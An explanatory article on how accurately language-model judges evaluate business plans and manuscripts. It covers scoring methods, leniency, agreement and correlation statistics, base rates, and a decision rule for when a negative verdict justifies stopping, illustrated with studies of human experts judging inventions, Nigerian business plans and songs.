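# How reliable language models are as judges of business plans and manuscripts

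## What a model is asked to judge, and how its accuracy is measured

A language model judge is a language model asked to score a piece of work, rank it against others, or accept or reject it. Engineers adopted the practice to grade other models' output cheaply and in bulk. People now use it on human work too. Conference organisers have run models on thousands of submitted papers, and anyone with an assistant such as ChatGPT can paste in a document and ask whether it is good.

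A founder might paste her plan for a meal-kit company into a model and ask whether to quit her job for it, and a novelist might paste in a manuscript that eleven agents have turned down and ask whether to abandon it. Both want to know about the future, and either may act on a negative answer. Whether that answer is accurate enough to justify telling them to stop depends on what the model judged and what researchers compared its judgments with when they called it accurate.

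### Diagnosis and verdict

The founder may get both a diagnosis and a verdict. A diagnosis identifies a specific flaw, such as a revenue forecast that counts renewals twice or an unsourced claim that the market is 40 million households. A verdict is an overall judgement of quality or prospects, such as "this business is unlikely to work". Similarly, the novelist might get the diagnosis that a character who dies in chapter 9 answers the phone in chapter 14, and the verdict that the book is unpublishable. An assistant can deliver both in one reply, in the same confident prose, so a user who finds that the diagnosis is right will tend to believe the verdict as well.

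That inference is weak. The founder can check the double counting against the plan in a minute, but the plan cannot show whether households will keep paying for meal kits, what a competitor will do next spring, or how she will change the plan once her first hundred customers complain. A flawed plan may also still succeed, since she can fix an arithmetic error in an afternoon, and a plan without errors may describe a product that nobody wants. The inference does hold for a fatal flaw, such as each box costing more to deliver than any customer will pay, but then the founder can check the reason herself and does not need to trust the model's overall opinion.

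Experiments on research papers show the same gap. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, planted one error in each of 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found 7 of them. They also wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one abstract was clearly better, and GPT-4 chose wrongly in 6, about as often as random guessing would. Both samples are very small, and the model is old.

A larger test, Lu, Luo and Yu's *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), compared a model's scores with a real outcome. GPT-4o refereed papers from finance meetings held in 2024, scoring each for originality, significance, correctness and exposition and giving one overall score. The researchers then checked which of 276 papers the top three finance journals published within two years. Papers with higher scores for correctness and exposition were more likely to be published. Scores for originality and significance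 did not detectably predict publication, even after the researchers added a well-known guide for referees, which stresses importance, to the prompt. GPT-5's scores followed much the same pattern. The journals published only 18 of the papers, so the test could have missed a weak signal in the originality scores. Scoring correctness draws on the same kind of reading as diagnosis, in which the model checks the argument on the page, though the score names no flaw. The model showed no detectable skill on the question closest to the founder's and the novelist's, which is whether the work matters to anyone else.

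The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used AI to review papers but not to score them or recommend decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of 22,977 papers received one AI review. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated these reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones, on a five-point scale, at identifying technical errors, but found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. This matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to give up, because they could mistake a list of twenty small flaws for a verdict that the work is bad.

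### How a model produces a verdict

The simplest judgment to ask for is a single score. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a score is one of these tokens. Suppose a model gives "7" a probability of 40%, "6" 35% and "5" 25%. The most likely score is 7 and the average is 6.15, but the user sees only one number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that the average matched human preferences better than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons. A chat assistant may also print a different score each time it judges the same text, which is why Lu and colleagues refereed every paper four times and averaged the scores.

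Single scores bunch together. GPT-4o's overall scores for the finance papers averaged 81.9 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 2.4, so an author who received an 82 had learned that the paper was ordinary for that group. The scores also tend to sit too high, a tendency known as leniency. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two models 165 submissions to a 2026 machine learning conference. The models' scores lay between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of manuscripts, rejected ones included, while human averages ran from 3.4 to 6.8. (Leniency is separate from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which varies with how the user asks.)

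A model can also choose between two works instead of scoring each one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested both methods on 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately, 60% of the pairs tied, against 4% when it compared them directly. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so it detected differences that the scores missed.

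Forced choices have their own problems. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers two smaller models whose separate scores for paired responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When asked to choose, the same models still picked a winner, and often picked the other response when asked again. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), direct comparison also favours wordy or assertive responses over better ones more often than separate scoring does. These findings would fit together if comparison helps models detect real differences but also leads them to prefer one response when the two are nearly equal; in Landesberg's data, accuracy rose from 66% on the narrowest gaps to 94% on the widest. A novelist with one manuscript has nothing to compare it with, so the model can only score it on its own.

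A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, and the model often gives a yes or no for each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this format with the other two. Rubrics help when someone can write down what good work contains. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics raised the models' average accuracy on one set of research reports from 0.55 to 0.71. On pairs of creative writing, where guessing gives 0.5, accuracy was about 0.58 with or without a rubric.

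### What a verdict can be checked against

Researchers need a standard to measure a model's accuracy. Expert opinion is the most convenient one, because researchers can ask editors, investors or referees to rate the same works and compare their ratings with the model's. This measures agreement, which is how closely two judges' scores or rankings match, whether or not either judge is right. Experts can make the same mistake as each other, and a model that repeated it would still agree with them. Their ratings can also depend on things other than the work, such as who wrote it. In a field experiment by Huber and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when it carried an unknown author's name, against 23% when it carried a Nobel laureate's.

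Audience preference is a different standard from expert judgment. Readers may love a novel that editors find clumsy, and customers may buy a product that investors thought trivial. Preference tests also have limits, since choosing between two short passages for a researcher is quite different from buying a book and finishing it.

The founder and the novelist are asking about a later outcome, such as sales, survival or publication. Predictive accuracy is how well verdicts match what later happened to the work. Outcomes depend on money, timing, marketing and luck as well as quality, so even a perfect judge of quality would predict them imperfectly. They also depend on gatekeepers. Referees and editors decide what a finance journal publishes, for example, so publication there is partly a measure of expert opinion. Outcomes can also be observed only for works that were released or submitted.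 If the novelist shelves the book because of the verdict, nobody can tell whether the model was right or whether the book was a missed success (a work judged poor that later succeeded, or would have).

### Rankings and correlations

Suppose readers rank four novels A, B, C, D and a model ranks them A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs of novels. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the differences between each novel's two ranks, is 0.8 for the same lists. Both measures range from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order).

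Many studies report Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, and readers easily overrate it. There is a way to translate it. The share of pairs that a judge puts in the right order is (1 + tau)/2. For normally distributed scores, tau equals (2/π) arcsin r, a result called Greiner's relation that appears in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017). Putting the two together:

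$$\text{share of pairs ordered correctly} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

| Correlation r | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.5 means that the judge puts two pairs in three in the right order, compared with one in two by chance. The table is also approximately correct for Spearman's coefficient. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives a formula that converts an r of 0.5 to a Spearman value of 0.48. Under the same assumptions, if the judge's scores and the outcomes correlate at 0.5, about one in eight of the works that end up in the best 5% will have received a below-average score.

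Correlations also overstate a judge's accuracy when the works differ widely in quality. In the main part of his study, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best response would have given. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which all four responses were good or all four were bad. Likewise, a judge could get a decent correlation on a set of novels by separating the illiterate from the competent, but that would be little use to a writer who wants to know how his competent manuscript compares with other competent ones.

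### Agreement beyond chance

A correlation ignores leniency altogether, because adding two points to every score leaves it unchanged. Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer, has a different defect: judges who mostly say no will mostly match. Suppose two literary agents each accept 5 of 100 manuscripts and have 2 choices in common. They both reject 92, so they agree on 94 of the 100. Yet two agents who accepted 5 each at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

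$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two agents score (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, illustrate why a study needs both kinds of figure: a judge that marks consistently 0.3 points too low can correlate with humans at 0.95 and have a kappa of 0.45.

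Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of judges. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports raw agreement of 0.827 among human judges of chatbot responses, but an alpha of 0.478. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) objects that when nearly every answer is the same, kappa and alpha can fall very low even though the judges almost always agree. Raw agreement should therefore be reported alongside them.

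### Precision, recall and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all works of a given kind that succeed. If 5% of business plans led to a successful company, a judge who predicted failure for every plan would be 95% accurate without reading any of them.

Suppose a judge reads the plans and calls 100 of them promising, and 30 of those succeed. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, here 30 of 100. Recall is the share of all the successful plans that the judge called promising, here 30 of 50, so the judge missed 20. The other 70 positive verdicts are cases of false encouragement, in which the judge calls a work promising and it then fails.

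| | Always "will fail" | Judge who reads the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| Recall of successes | 0% | 60% |
| Precision of "promising" | no such verdicts | 30% |
| Share of "will fail" verdicts that prove right | 95% | 98% |
| Kappa with the outcome | 0 | 0.36 |

The useful judge has the lower accuracy. The fourth row matters most to the founder. When the judge who read her plan says it will fail, that verdict is right 98% of the time, but the same verdict would be right 95% of the time if nobody had read the plan. Whether the three-point difference justifies advising her to stop depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

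Precision and recall apply to diagnosis as well. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of automated reviewers, the system with the highest recall found 59% to 68% of the critical flaws in papers, partly because it listed so many flaws. Together, the two measures can also show that a judge is too lenient. In *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025), models answered yes/no questions about research plans that experts had already graded. GPT-5-mini said yes to 97% of the points that the experts had passed, but only 74% of its yeses were correct.

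Some judges state a probability instead of a yes or no. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 20% of the plans it gives a 20% chance succeed. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects calibration, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the plan succeeds and 0.04 if it fails. Calibration alone does not protect against the base-rate trap, because if 5% of plans succeed, a judge that gives every plan a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one plan from another.

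The three journals published 6.5% of the finance papers, so a referee who rejected every paper would have been right 93.5% of the time. GPT-4o was more useful than that referee because its scores partly separated the papers those journals published from the rest. Lu and colleagues report that papers scoring one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published there, an increase of 2.9 percentage points. About nine in ten papers with such a score were still not published in those journals.

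## When a negative verdict justifies advising someone to stop

A judge whose predictions of failure are right 96% of the time can still give bad advice by telling people to stop, because the few successes it rejects may be worth more than everyone else saves by stopping. Whether to advise someone to stop depends on how likely success still is after the verdict, what success would be worth, and how much more money and time the project would take.

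### The stopping rule

Suppose 1,000 founders each show a judge a plan, and 9% of them would succeed if they went on. The judge wrongly rejects 30% of the founders who would succeed and correctly rejects 80% of those who would fail. Of the 90 founders who would succeed, 27 get a negative verdict, and so do 728 of the 910 who would fail. So 27 of the 755 founders who get a negative verdict, or 3.6%, would succeed if they went on.

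Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any judge. Let *p* be the base rate, *m* the share of successes that the judge misses and *r* the share of failures that it correctly rejects. The chance of success after a negative verdict is

$$q = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)\,r}$$

Now let *V* be the value of success and *C* the cost still to be spent, in time as well as money. *C* leaves out whatever the founder has already spent, since stopping will not bring it back. Going on costs *C* for certain and brings *V* with probability *q*, so on average it is worthwhile if

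$$qV > C$$

Suppose the meal-kit founder needs another $20,000 to continue. If success would be worth $300,000 to her, continuing has an expected value of about $10,700, which is less than it costs, so she should stop. If success would be worth $2 million, the expected value is about $71,500 and she should continue, even though the plan and the verdict are the same.

The break-even value of success is *C*/*q*, or about $559,000. Before she consulted the judge, it was $20,000/0.09, or about $222,000. A negative verdict therefore changes her decision only if success is worth between $222,000 and $559,000. Below that range, the base rate was already reason enough to stop, and above it, she should go on despite the verdict.

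The error rates in this example are close to those of a Canadian service that charged inventors for an expert review of a new product idea. Åstebro and Koehler (2007) studied the service in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. Of 559 ideas that it reviewed between 1989 and 1993, 60 later sold. The experts had advised against 15 of those 60, and against 396 of the 499 that never sold, so 3.6% of the ideas they rejected later sold. Some inventors may have given up because of the advice, but Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that this effect was small.

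A product can also sell and still lose money. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those with the two best ratings and −28.5% for those the experts had called doubtful. A negative verdict may therefore be a reason to lower *V* as well as *q*.

### How accurate the judge has to be

The table keeps the 9% base rate and the $20,000 cost, and changes only the judge.

| Judge | Successes missed | Failures rejected | Chance of success after a negative verdict | Break-even value of success |
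|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts unrelated to outcomes | 80% | 80% | 9.0% | $222,000 |
| Weak | 40% | 60% | 6.2% | $323,000 |
| The worked example | 30% | 80% | 3.6% | $559,000 |
| Better at rejecting failures | 30% | 95% | 3.0% | $660,000 |
| Better at recognising successes | 10% | 80% | 1.2% | $1.64 million |

Rejecting more of the failures barely lowers *q*. Even a judge that rejected every failure would leave *q* at 2.9% if it still missed 30% of the successes. Cutting the misses from 30% to 10% reduces *q* to a third of its original value. When success is worth $2 million, a negative verdict from a judge that rejects 80% of failures justifies stopping only if the judge misses no more than about 8% of successes. The Canadian experts missed 25%.

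The experts' later record was worse. They rated 83% of 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001 as doubtful, and 7% of those sold, compared with 9% of all the ideas. Judging from the published figures, they wrongly doubted about 26 of the 40 successes. Their overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 79% to 81%, because they rejected more of the failures.

How harsh the verdict is also matters. In the earlier sample, the experts strongly advised 70 inventors to stop, and one of those ideas (1.4%) sold. They called another 341 ideas doubtful, and 4% of those sold. If success is worth $1 million and pursuing it costs $20,000, the founder should stop when her chance is below 2%. The harsher rating would therefore justify stopping and the milder one would not, although one sale in 70 gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best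 cut-off for a graded medical test depends on how likely the disease was beforehand, and that doctors who treat the result as a fixed yes or no will test too little. By the same reasoning, no single score out of 100 from a language model judge can mean "stop" for everybody.

### Investors and advisers should fear different errors

Suppose an investor uses the judge from the worked example to screen the same 1,000 plans and can fund ten. The judge calls 245 plans promising, of which 63 would succeed. Ten picked at random from those 245 would include 2.6 successes on average, compared with 0.9 if she picked from all 1,000. The 27 missed successes matter little to her, because she already has more good plans than she can fund. False encouragement hurts her more, because each bad plan she funds takes one of her ten places. She should want high precision, and at least one benchmark that tests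 whether models can pick out successful founders accordingly weights precision more heavily than recall.

Unlike an investor, a founder has no pile of other plans to choose from, so wrongly advising her to stop costs her everything the company would have earned, while wrongly encouraging her costs her the $20,000. If all 755 rejected founders stopped, they would save $15.1 million. They would forgo $8.1 million if each success were worth $300,000, which would leave them better off as a group, but $54 million if each were worth $2 million. A judge that serves investors well can therefore harm founders who consult it directly.

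### Skewed payoffs

*V* has to be the average value of a success, which for business ideas can be far from the typical value. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, followed 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Of those 75, 60% lost money and six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had invested in the whole set would have earned an average return of 11.4%. Returns on startups backed by venture capital are also skewed. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied American startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross return.

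This makes missed successes expensive. Suppose 26 of the 27 in the worked example would each have been worth $300,000, and the last would have been worth $50 million. The average is then about $2.1 million, so that one company changes the right advice for the whole group from "stop" to "go on". Nobody can tell in advance which founder has that company, including the judge, which rejected all 27.

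With payoffs like these, investors also have to worry about missing successes. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, estimate that 5% of American venture capitalists made about 90% of the net profits. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, in *Catching outliers*, report that major venture firms will make an early-stage investment if a single partner champions it, though they usually require a majority for later stages. The firms say they want to catch outliers. The researchers argue that the best projects may excel in some respects but be flawed in others, so a committee that needs broad agreement would turn them down.

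Because returns are skewed, whether a founder should stop also depends on her savings. An investor with a hundred companies can expect something near the average return, but a founder gets one try, with a 96% chance of losing her $20,000 after a negative verdict. Economists often model caution about such bets by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. On that assumption, a founder with $500,000 in savings should pursue the $2 million prize if her chance of winning it is above 2.5%, so she should continue at 3.6%. A founder with $50,000 in savings would need a chance of 12%, so she should stop, even with the same plan and verdict. The judge therefore needs information about a founder's savings to advise her correctly.

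### A cheap test often beats both choices

In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Without further information, it loses $10 on average and nobody should fund it. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then earn $890 on average, and after a bad result the investor could abandon it. The experiment is therefore worth paying for at any price below $89.

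The meal-kit founder could do something similar. She might spend $1,000 delivering boxes to 50 households and see how many reorder. Suppose that 80% of the ideas that would succeed pass this test, and 10% of those that would fail. She goes on only if hers passes. Starting from the 3.6% chance that the negative verdict left her, her average gain or loss is:

| Choice | If success is worth $300,000 | If success is worth $2 million |
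|---|---|---|
| Stop | $0 | $0 |
| Go on | −$9,300 | $51,500 |
| Test first | $5,100 | $53,700 |

Testing is the best option in both columns. It is also better than stopping for the cautious founder with $50,000 in savings, because seven times in eight she loses only the $1,000.

Stopping is much harder to justify when the founder can run the test first. When success is worth $300,000 and her only alternative is to go on, a judge who rejects 80% of failures could wrongly reject up to 58% of successes and still be right to advise stopping. Once she can test, stopping straight away is best only if her chance of success is below 1.3%. A rejection establishes that only if the judge wrongly rejects fewer than 11% of successes. If her chance is above 23%, she should go on without testing. Doctors face the same three-way choice, and Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision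 making* (1980) derives two such thresholds for them. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test first in between.

Some projects can't be tested cheaply. Kerr and colleagues point out that a new way of producing renewable energy may need a full-scale plant before anyone knows whether it works, which is one reason venture capitalists have largely avoided such companies. A novelist can show three chapters to strangers for almost nothing, but their reactions are weaker evidence of how the book will sell than repeat orders are of how a meal-kit company will do.

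Continuing can itself be a test if the founder is free to quit. Manso's *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2014) argues that earlier studies made self-employment look worse than it is because they left out the option to quit. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur’s Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, almost 52% of the entrepreneurship spells in Manso's data lasted less than two years, and people whose businesses failed could return quickly to salaried work. *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* likewise finds that the option to return to paid work raises the expected lifetime value of trying self-employment. If a founder plans to check her sales after three months and quit if they are poor, *C* is initially only three months' costs.

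### What the judge does not know

One objection to the rule is that the founder may have evidence that is not in her plan, such as a waiting list of customers. If such lists are four times as common among plans that succeed as among plans that fail, her odds of success quadruple, which raises her chance from 3.6% to about 13% and lowers the break-even value of success to about $155,000. This adjustment only works for evidence the judge has not seen. A strong feeling that the idea is good should count for little, because founders with bad ideas have it too. The Canadian analysts avoided personal contact with inventors for a similar reason. They thought they were useful because they gave an outsider's view to people who might be too optimistic.

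Another objection is that people do not write novels only to sell them. If the work has a value *B* of its own, going on is worthwhile when

$$qV + B > C$$

If a novelist would gladly spend her evenings writing even if no one published the result, *B* is larger than *C*, and no sales forecast could justify telling her to stop. A poor forecast could still be a good reason for her to keep her job. Founders may have similar motives. *Seeking the roots of entrepreneurship* notes that people start and keep running businesses despite low returns for the risk, which standard theories of risk and return do not fully explain.

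Praise is not a safe default either. The Canadian experts encouraged 148 inventors, and 103 of them never sold anything. False encouragement also often costs much more than the $20,000 in the example. If the founder must also give up two years of a $60,000 salary, *C* is $140,000. Even a $2 million success is then not worth pursuing at a 3.6% chance, and an adviser who persuaded her to go ahead would cost her about $68,500 on average.

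### Three strengths of negative advice

"This draft is weak" is a claim about the current text. To make it responsibly, a judge has to rank drafts roughly as competent readers would, and it helps if it can name flaws the writer can check. It doesn't need to know anything about sales. If the judge is wrong, the writer may waste some weeks on revision or spoil a good passage, but she still has the book. Even a correct claim is weak evidence of what the next draft will be like.

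"Your odds are low" is a forecast, so the judge needs predictive accuracy. The founder learns something new only if the forecast puts her odds below the base rate. The judge should then be able to say how low they are, which requires calibration. Åstebro and Koehler's experts ranked the 1989–1993 ideas well, but the probabilities the researchers derived from their judgments were too extreme and generally too high. Åstebro and Koehler suggest correcting this with a table showing how often past ideas with each rating succeeded. A language model judge needs a similar record for the kind of work it is judging. Without one, the founder cannot use a model's "3%" in the stopping rule.

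Telling someone to stop requires all of that and much more. The judge must miss so few successes that *q* falls below *C*/*V*, or below the lower threshold if a cheap test exists. The adviser must also know what success is worth to the person, what she would do instead, how much she can afford to lose and whether she enjoys the work. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original medical rule for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values, and revises it to include them. A manuscript or business plan contains little of this information. The author has most of it, so a judge with known error rates could give her a conditional answer: stop if success would be worth less than $559,000 to you, you would not do the work for its own sake and you have no cheap way to test the idea.

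## How well human experts predict success

Measuring how many successes a judge misses requires finding out, years later, what happened to the works it rejected. Two studies did this for human experts, with very different results. Experts at a Canadian service sorted inventions well, at least for five years, while the judges of a Nigerian competition could hardly tell which businesses would do better.

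### Grading inventions in Canada

The Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario, was the Canadian service whose experts missed 25% of the successes. An inventor paid about $185 and sent in a description of the idea, with any sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, usually an engineer, looked for similar products in databases and in a library of past reviews. The analyst then gave the idea an A (very good), B (moderate) or C (a critical flaw) on each of 37 attributes, such as technical feasibility, production cost, expected competition and profitability. The analyst chose an overall grade by judgment, without a formula, and presented it to colleagues, who settled the final grade together. A review took five to seven hours.

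Åstebro and Koehler used telephone surveys that asked inventors whether they had ever sold the invention or a later, improved version of it.

| Overall grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Share that sold | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share that sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go forward, returns likely modest | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
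| D: doubtful, development not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: strongly advised to stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All ideas | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

In the earlier period, the share of ideas that sold fell with each lower grade. When an idea that sold is paired with one that didn't, the one that sold had the better grade 81% of the time (counting ties as half). In the later period, the figure was only about 60%. By then the experts were giving a D to five ideas in six, so the grades couldn't separate many ideas. The same senior analyst worked there for nearly all of both periods, so a judge's good record in one period doesn't guarantee a good record in the next.

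Some of the experts' early success came from identifying existing problems. They typically gave a D to ideas that offered little new over products already on sale, and reserved the E for ideas with obvious technical flaws that they believed nobody could correct. An analyst can find such problems by reading the documents and searching a database, without forecasting demand. The bar for success was also low, since any sales revenue counted.

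### Good ranking, doubtful probabilities

The experts gave grades, so Åstebro and Koehler had to derive probabilities from those grades. They built a statistical model that used the attribute ratings to predict whether the experts would give an idea one of the top three grades. They then treated the model's probability of a good grade as the experts' probability that the idea would sell. These probabilities were too high and too extreme (too close to 0 or 1).

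Åstebro and Koehler blame the way the analysts worked. The analysts compared each idea with a few similar ones from the library and did not ask how often ideas succeed in general. They also got poor feedback, because the program learned about outcomes mainly by clipping newspaper articles. Under these conditions, an analyst can see that one idea is stronger than another and still have little sense of how likely either is to sell.

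The evidence that the experts ranked the ideas well is stronger than the evidence that they were too optimistic. They gave 26% of the ideas one of the top three grades, and 11% sold, so probabilities derived this way were bound to average more than twice the true rate. But a C, the lowest of the three grades, told the inventor to expect modest returns from a limited, part-time effort, which is hardly a prediction that the idea was likely to sell. Before seeing any outcome data, the senior analyst said the program expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed, close to the actual 11%.

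The experts' intuition seems to have added little to their attribute ratings. The statistical model, which used ten of the attributes, reproduced 90% of their decisions. In the other 56 cases, 9% of the ideas that the experts favoured and 11% of those that the model favoured went on to sell, both close to the base rate.

*The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006) tests an even simpler rule, which counts each idea's good and bad attributes separately and predicts the outcome from the two counts. The rule was correct for 86.0% of ideas from a period not used to build it, but predicting failure for every idea would have been correct for 89.3% of ideas in 1989–1993 and 91.4% in 1994–2001. At 86% accuracy, the rule would beat always predicting failure only if more than 14% of the ideas sold. It may still be more useful than always predicting failure, but its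 accuracy alone cannot show that.

Other experts have done worse. Åstebro and Koehler cite a study by Zacharakis and Meyer in which 51 experienced venture capitalists predicted the outcomes of early-stage projects. Their average accuracy was between 17% and 40%, while a formula that gave every attribute equal weight was 60% accurate.

### Scoring business plans in Nigeria

YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition for entrepreneurs aged 40 or younger, attracted 23,844 applications in 2011. After a basic screening, the organisers offered the best 6,000 applicants a four-day course and received 4,517 business plans. The plans averaged 13,000 words, plus spreadsheets. Twenty judges who knew Nigerian business scored the plans without seeing the applicants' names, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The organisers chose 2,400 semi-finalists by score and gave 1,200 of them grants averaging almost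 $50,000. They picked 480 winners for their scores and drew the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

McKenzie and Sansone (*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, 2019) compared the judges' scores with firms' survival, employment, sales and profits three years later. A grant improves a firm's prospects whatever the quality of its plan, so they analysed winners and non-winners separately, with more than 1,050 firms in each group. Among non-winners, higher scores went with slightly worse results on all four measures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Among winners, scores were weakly related to employment, but the relation was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for grant size. Scores did not predict winners' survival, sales or profits.

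There was plenty of variation to predict. Non-winners' scores ranged from 2 to 73 out of 100, and only 58% of non-winners had a business three years later. Among winners still in business, a firm at the 90th percentile made 100 times as much profit as one at the 10th.

The judges also scored ten criteria, and some of these scores predicted success better than the total did. Among the non-winners, the score for the applicant's ability to manage was related to all four outcomes, even after a correction for the number of tests, but it predicted none of them among the winners. The score for the judge's overall impression of a plan's chances was not significantly related to success in either group.

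One possible explanation is that the judges were inconsistent. An independent team re-scored 204 plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original team's. The two teams were therefore about equally lenient, but they could still have ranked the plans quite differently.

McKenzie and Sansone also gave three machine learning methods up to 566 facts about each applicant, from work history to individual answers on a puzzle test. They trained the methods on 80% of the firms and tested them on the rest. For survival among the non-winners, the results were:

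| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Same answer for every firm | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | no better |
| Machine learning | 60.2% to 66.2% |
| Short lists of traits chosen by economists | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| Score on the puzzle test alone | 67.1% |

For sales and profits, no method explained more than 13% of the variation among non-winners or 4% among winners. The judges did slightly better at identifying the top performers. The tenth of firms they scored highest included 13% to 16% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with 10% for a random pick. Machine learning and the economists' models typically found about 20%, but each test group had only about 21 top-tenth firms, so the differences are very uncertain.

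None of the algorithms used the text of the plans, which McKenzie and Sansone did not have. They found that more facts about the applicants and more flexible statistics did not help much. This does not rule out that a language model could find something in the 13,000 words that the judges missed.

### Did earlier screening hide the judges' skill?

The Nigerian judges saw only applicants who had passed the first screening, and most of the firms that McKenzie and Sansone followed had reached the semi-finals on those judges' scores. If screening removes the weakest applicants, those who remain are more alike, and any judge will look less skilled. For example, 64% of those invited to the course had a university education, compared with only 5.5% of young Nigerians, and among the firms in the study it no longer predicted success.

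The Canadian figures give an idea of the size of this effect. Ideas graded A to C were the top 26%, about the same share as the Nigerian organisers kept after their first screening. Within that group, the experts ordered 70% of pairs correctly in 1989–1993, compared with 81% among all ideas. Screening therefore removed about a third of their advantage over guessing.

It probably can't explain the whole Nigerian result. If scores and profits had correlated at 0.3 among all 23,844 applicants, and the organisers had kept only the top tenth by score, the correlation among those kept would be about 0.13, assuming normally distributed scores. A sample of 1,050 firms would usually be large enough to detect that. McKenzie and Sansone add that some of the firms they followed had plans with terrible scores, yet did no worse than the others.

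The null result may also be partly specific to this competition. McKenzie and Sansone cite a smaller study by Fafchamps and Woodruff of a competition in Ghana, where judges' evaluations had some predictive power. The firms there had been running for nine years on average, so the judges had a track record to assess.

### The same songs in eight markets

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how much luck can affect a work's success. The researchers built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could play 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the rest at random to eight separate copies of the site. Each copy started with every download count at zero and also showed visitors how often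 earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no download counts. In the eight copies, where visitors did see the counts, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider, and a song's share of downloads varied more between copies than chance differences between visitors would explain. Both effects grew when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

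This happens because people sample so little. Half of the visitors played no more than one song (Salganik et al., supplement), and the download counts influenced which one they chose. A few early downloads, which were partly luck, could therefore bring a song more listeners and more downloads.

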